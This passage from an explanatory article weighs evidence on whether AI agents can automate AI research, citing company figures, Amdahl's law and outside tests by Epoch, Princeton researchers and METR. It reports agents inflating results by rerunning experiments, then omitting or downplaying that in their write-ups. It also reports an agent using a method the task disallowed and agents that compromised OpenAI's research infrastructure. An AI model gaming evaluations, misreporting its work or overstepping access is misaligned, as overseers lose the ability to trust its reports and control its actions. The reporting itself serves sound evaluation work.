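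OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for their agents. Agents finished 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still had trouble planning experiments, and that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

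*OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (Infobae, 2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the team responsible for pre-training, the long first stage of training on text, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the same team said it had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

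A few recollections are weak evidence, and it is hard to say how much credit a conversation deserves. Still, this is a better sign of a bootstrapping method than any count of lines of code, because an AI system helped decide how its successor would learn, which GPT-3 did not do.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That threshold is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to such an engineer equipped with a model from 2024. OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", requires something much closer to full automation.

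### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

Making one part of a job faster helps only as much as the other parts allow. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If *f* is 80 per cent and *s* is 52, the figures from Anthropic's code and its speed test, the whole job becomes only 4.6 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only five times faster. If AI could do 95 per cent of the work at the same speed, the job would become 14.6 times faster. Anthropic's two figures measure different things, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a company could report a 52-fold gain on one task and a much smaller one overall.

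Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than staff can review it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on whatever is hardest to automate. But as the fraction of work left to people shrinks, each further piece that AI takes over produces a larger gain than the one before, so progress could stay modest for a long time and then speed up sharply.

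### Tests from outside the companies

The research organisation Epoch AI used a test called InnovationEval to find out whether an agent could go through the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it works (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent receives a strong existing method for training a language model further after its initial training, and has to invent a better one. The agent's method is compared with SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers introduced SDPO in a 2026 paper that was too recent for the two models in the main test to have seen. Epoch gave each of these models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running eight AI chips for about 16 days, and no internet access.

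The score is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent's method recovered. Sol's method recovered 35 per cent on a generous count, but it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from something the task did not allow. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part, the share fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

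Both agents presented their results as better than they were. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky ones. This can make a useless method look good. If scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The agents' notes showed that they understood this, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

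Epoch also tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. So agents had trouble getting a good idea to work as well as coming up with one, which casts doubt on the view that people now only need to supply ideas and let AI do the rest.

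Anthropic's speed test gives a very different impression partly because a program's speed is easier to measure than the benefit of a new training method. Running time is nearly the same each time, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and trust each result. The benefit of a new training method may appear only after hours of computing, and random variation can hide it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more open-ended task, set by a Princeton-led group. The group had agents write their own papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Claude Opus 4.8 did the main runs, each with six days and $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

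The agents had read the literature, set up the equipment and run hundreds of experiments. They had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims on the first day, never changed course afterward, and spent less than half of their budgets. When automatic reviews of their drafts identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, the agents mainly added caveats.

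Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the logs support the verdict, because the agent received accurate criticism and had money left to act on it, yet only reworded its conclusions more cautiously. A larger budget would not have supplied what the agent was missing.

Contests with a clear score give agents a better chance. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that fail. METR gave six models an advanced version of the code and up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5.5 improved the code by about 1 per cent and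 Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The best agents made small improvements more cheaply than people did, but people achieved more with larger budgets.

Later models did much better. The company Prime Intellect had a range of models attempt the speedrun without internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined techniques much like those already in the literature.

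People also dispute how much credit such a combination deserves in PreTrainBench, a benchmark for AI agents that do pre-training, where agents can reuse known recipes. Reuse is a good reason to deny that an agent has made a discovery, but a weaker reason to deny that it can speed up AI development, since human engineers also spend most of their time combining known techniques. A system that could only combine known techniques would make fast progress until it had used up the good combinations, and would then need somebody to invent a new technique.

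### Who expects the loop to close

In October 2026, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues), found that AI already did significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. Companies may have internal systems that they have not described. The paper also noted that companies don't systematically report how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that an AI suggested. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra a month later began to fill that gap, but did not contradict the main finding.

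People who expect AI systems to take over AI research soon usually base their argument on what the work involves. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, assumes that AI research consists largely of making software more efficient, running experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. On that view, companies will soon have hundreds of thousands of automated researchers that don't tire. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

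Anthropic makes a similar argument about ideas. Inventions as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. A system that does this well could speed up progress without producing a great idea. The company also suspects that models will eventually acquire research judgement, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It considers a stall unlikely but possible, and grants that more data and compute might not provide judgement.

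The Princeton study is the best evidence for the view that judgement is the obstacle, and Anthropic's figure of 20 per cent against good human decisions also supports it. Neither shows that the obstacle is permanent. One of the OpenAI researchers in the November report had no confidence that people would stay ahead at producing ideas for much longer. But judgement still lacks the easy automatic checks that made rapid progress in coding possible, so it may improve more slowly.

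A second group of doubts concerns hardware. More agents can propose more experiments, but each experiment needs chips and electricity, and building factories and power stations takes years. OpenAI expects compute to become more of a limit as other obstacles disappear. Agents can help by finding more efficient methods, as AlphaEvolve did, but gains of 1 per cent are too small to replace new data centres. People may also choose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September the heads of both companies urged slower development.

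Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, raised a more general objection in a 2018 report for the European Parliament. He argued that intelligence develops only in response to challenges, and that more capable designs need more testing. If so, self-improvement should slow down as systems become more intelligent, and Good's intelligence explosion would never start.

AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it could test itself in millions of chess games within hours. When a computer can simulate the challenge exactly, testing is fast and gets faster with better hardware. Bentley's argument is stronger for general intelligence, because nobody can simulate most of the work people do, and some results take time. Anthropic concedes that no amount of intelligence removes the need to wait to learn what a drug does over decades of use. AI research involves less waiting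 than medicine because its experiments run on computers, but a large model still takes months to train, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.
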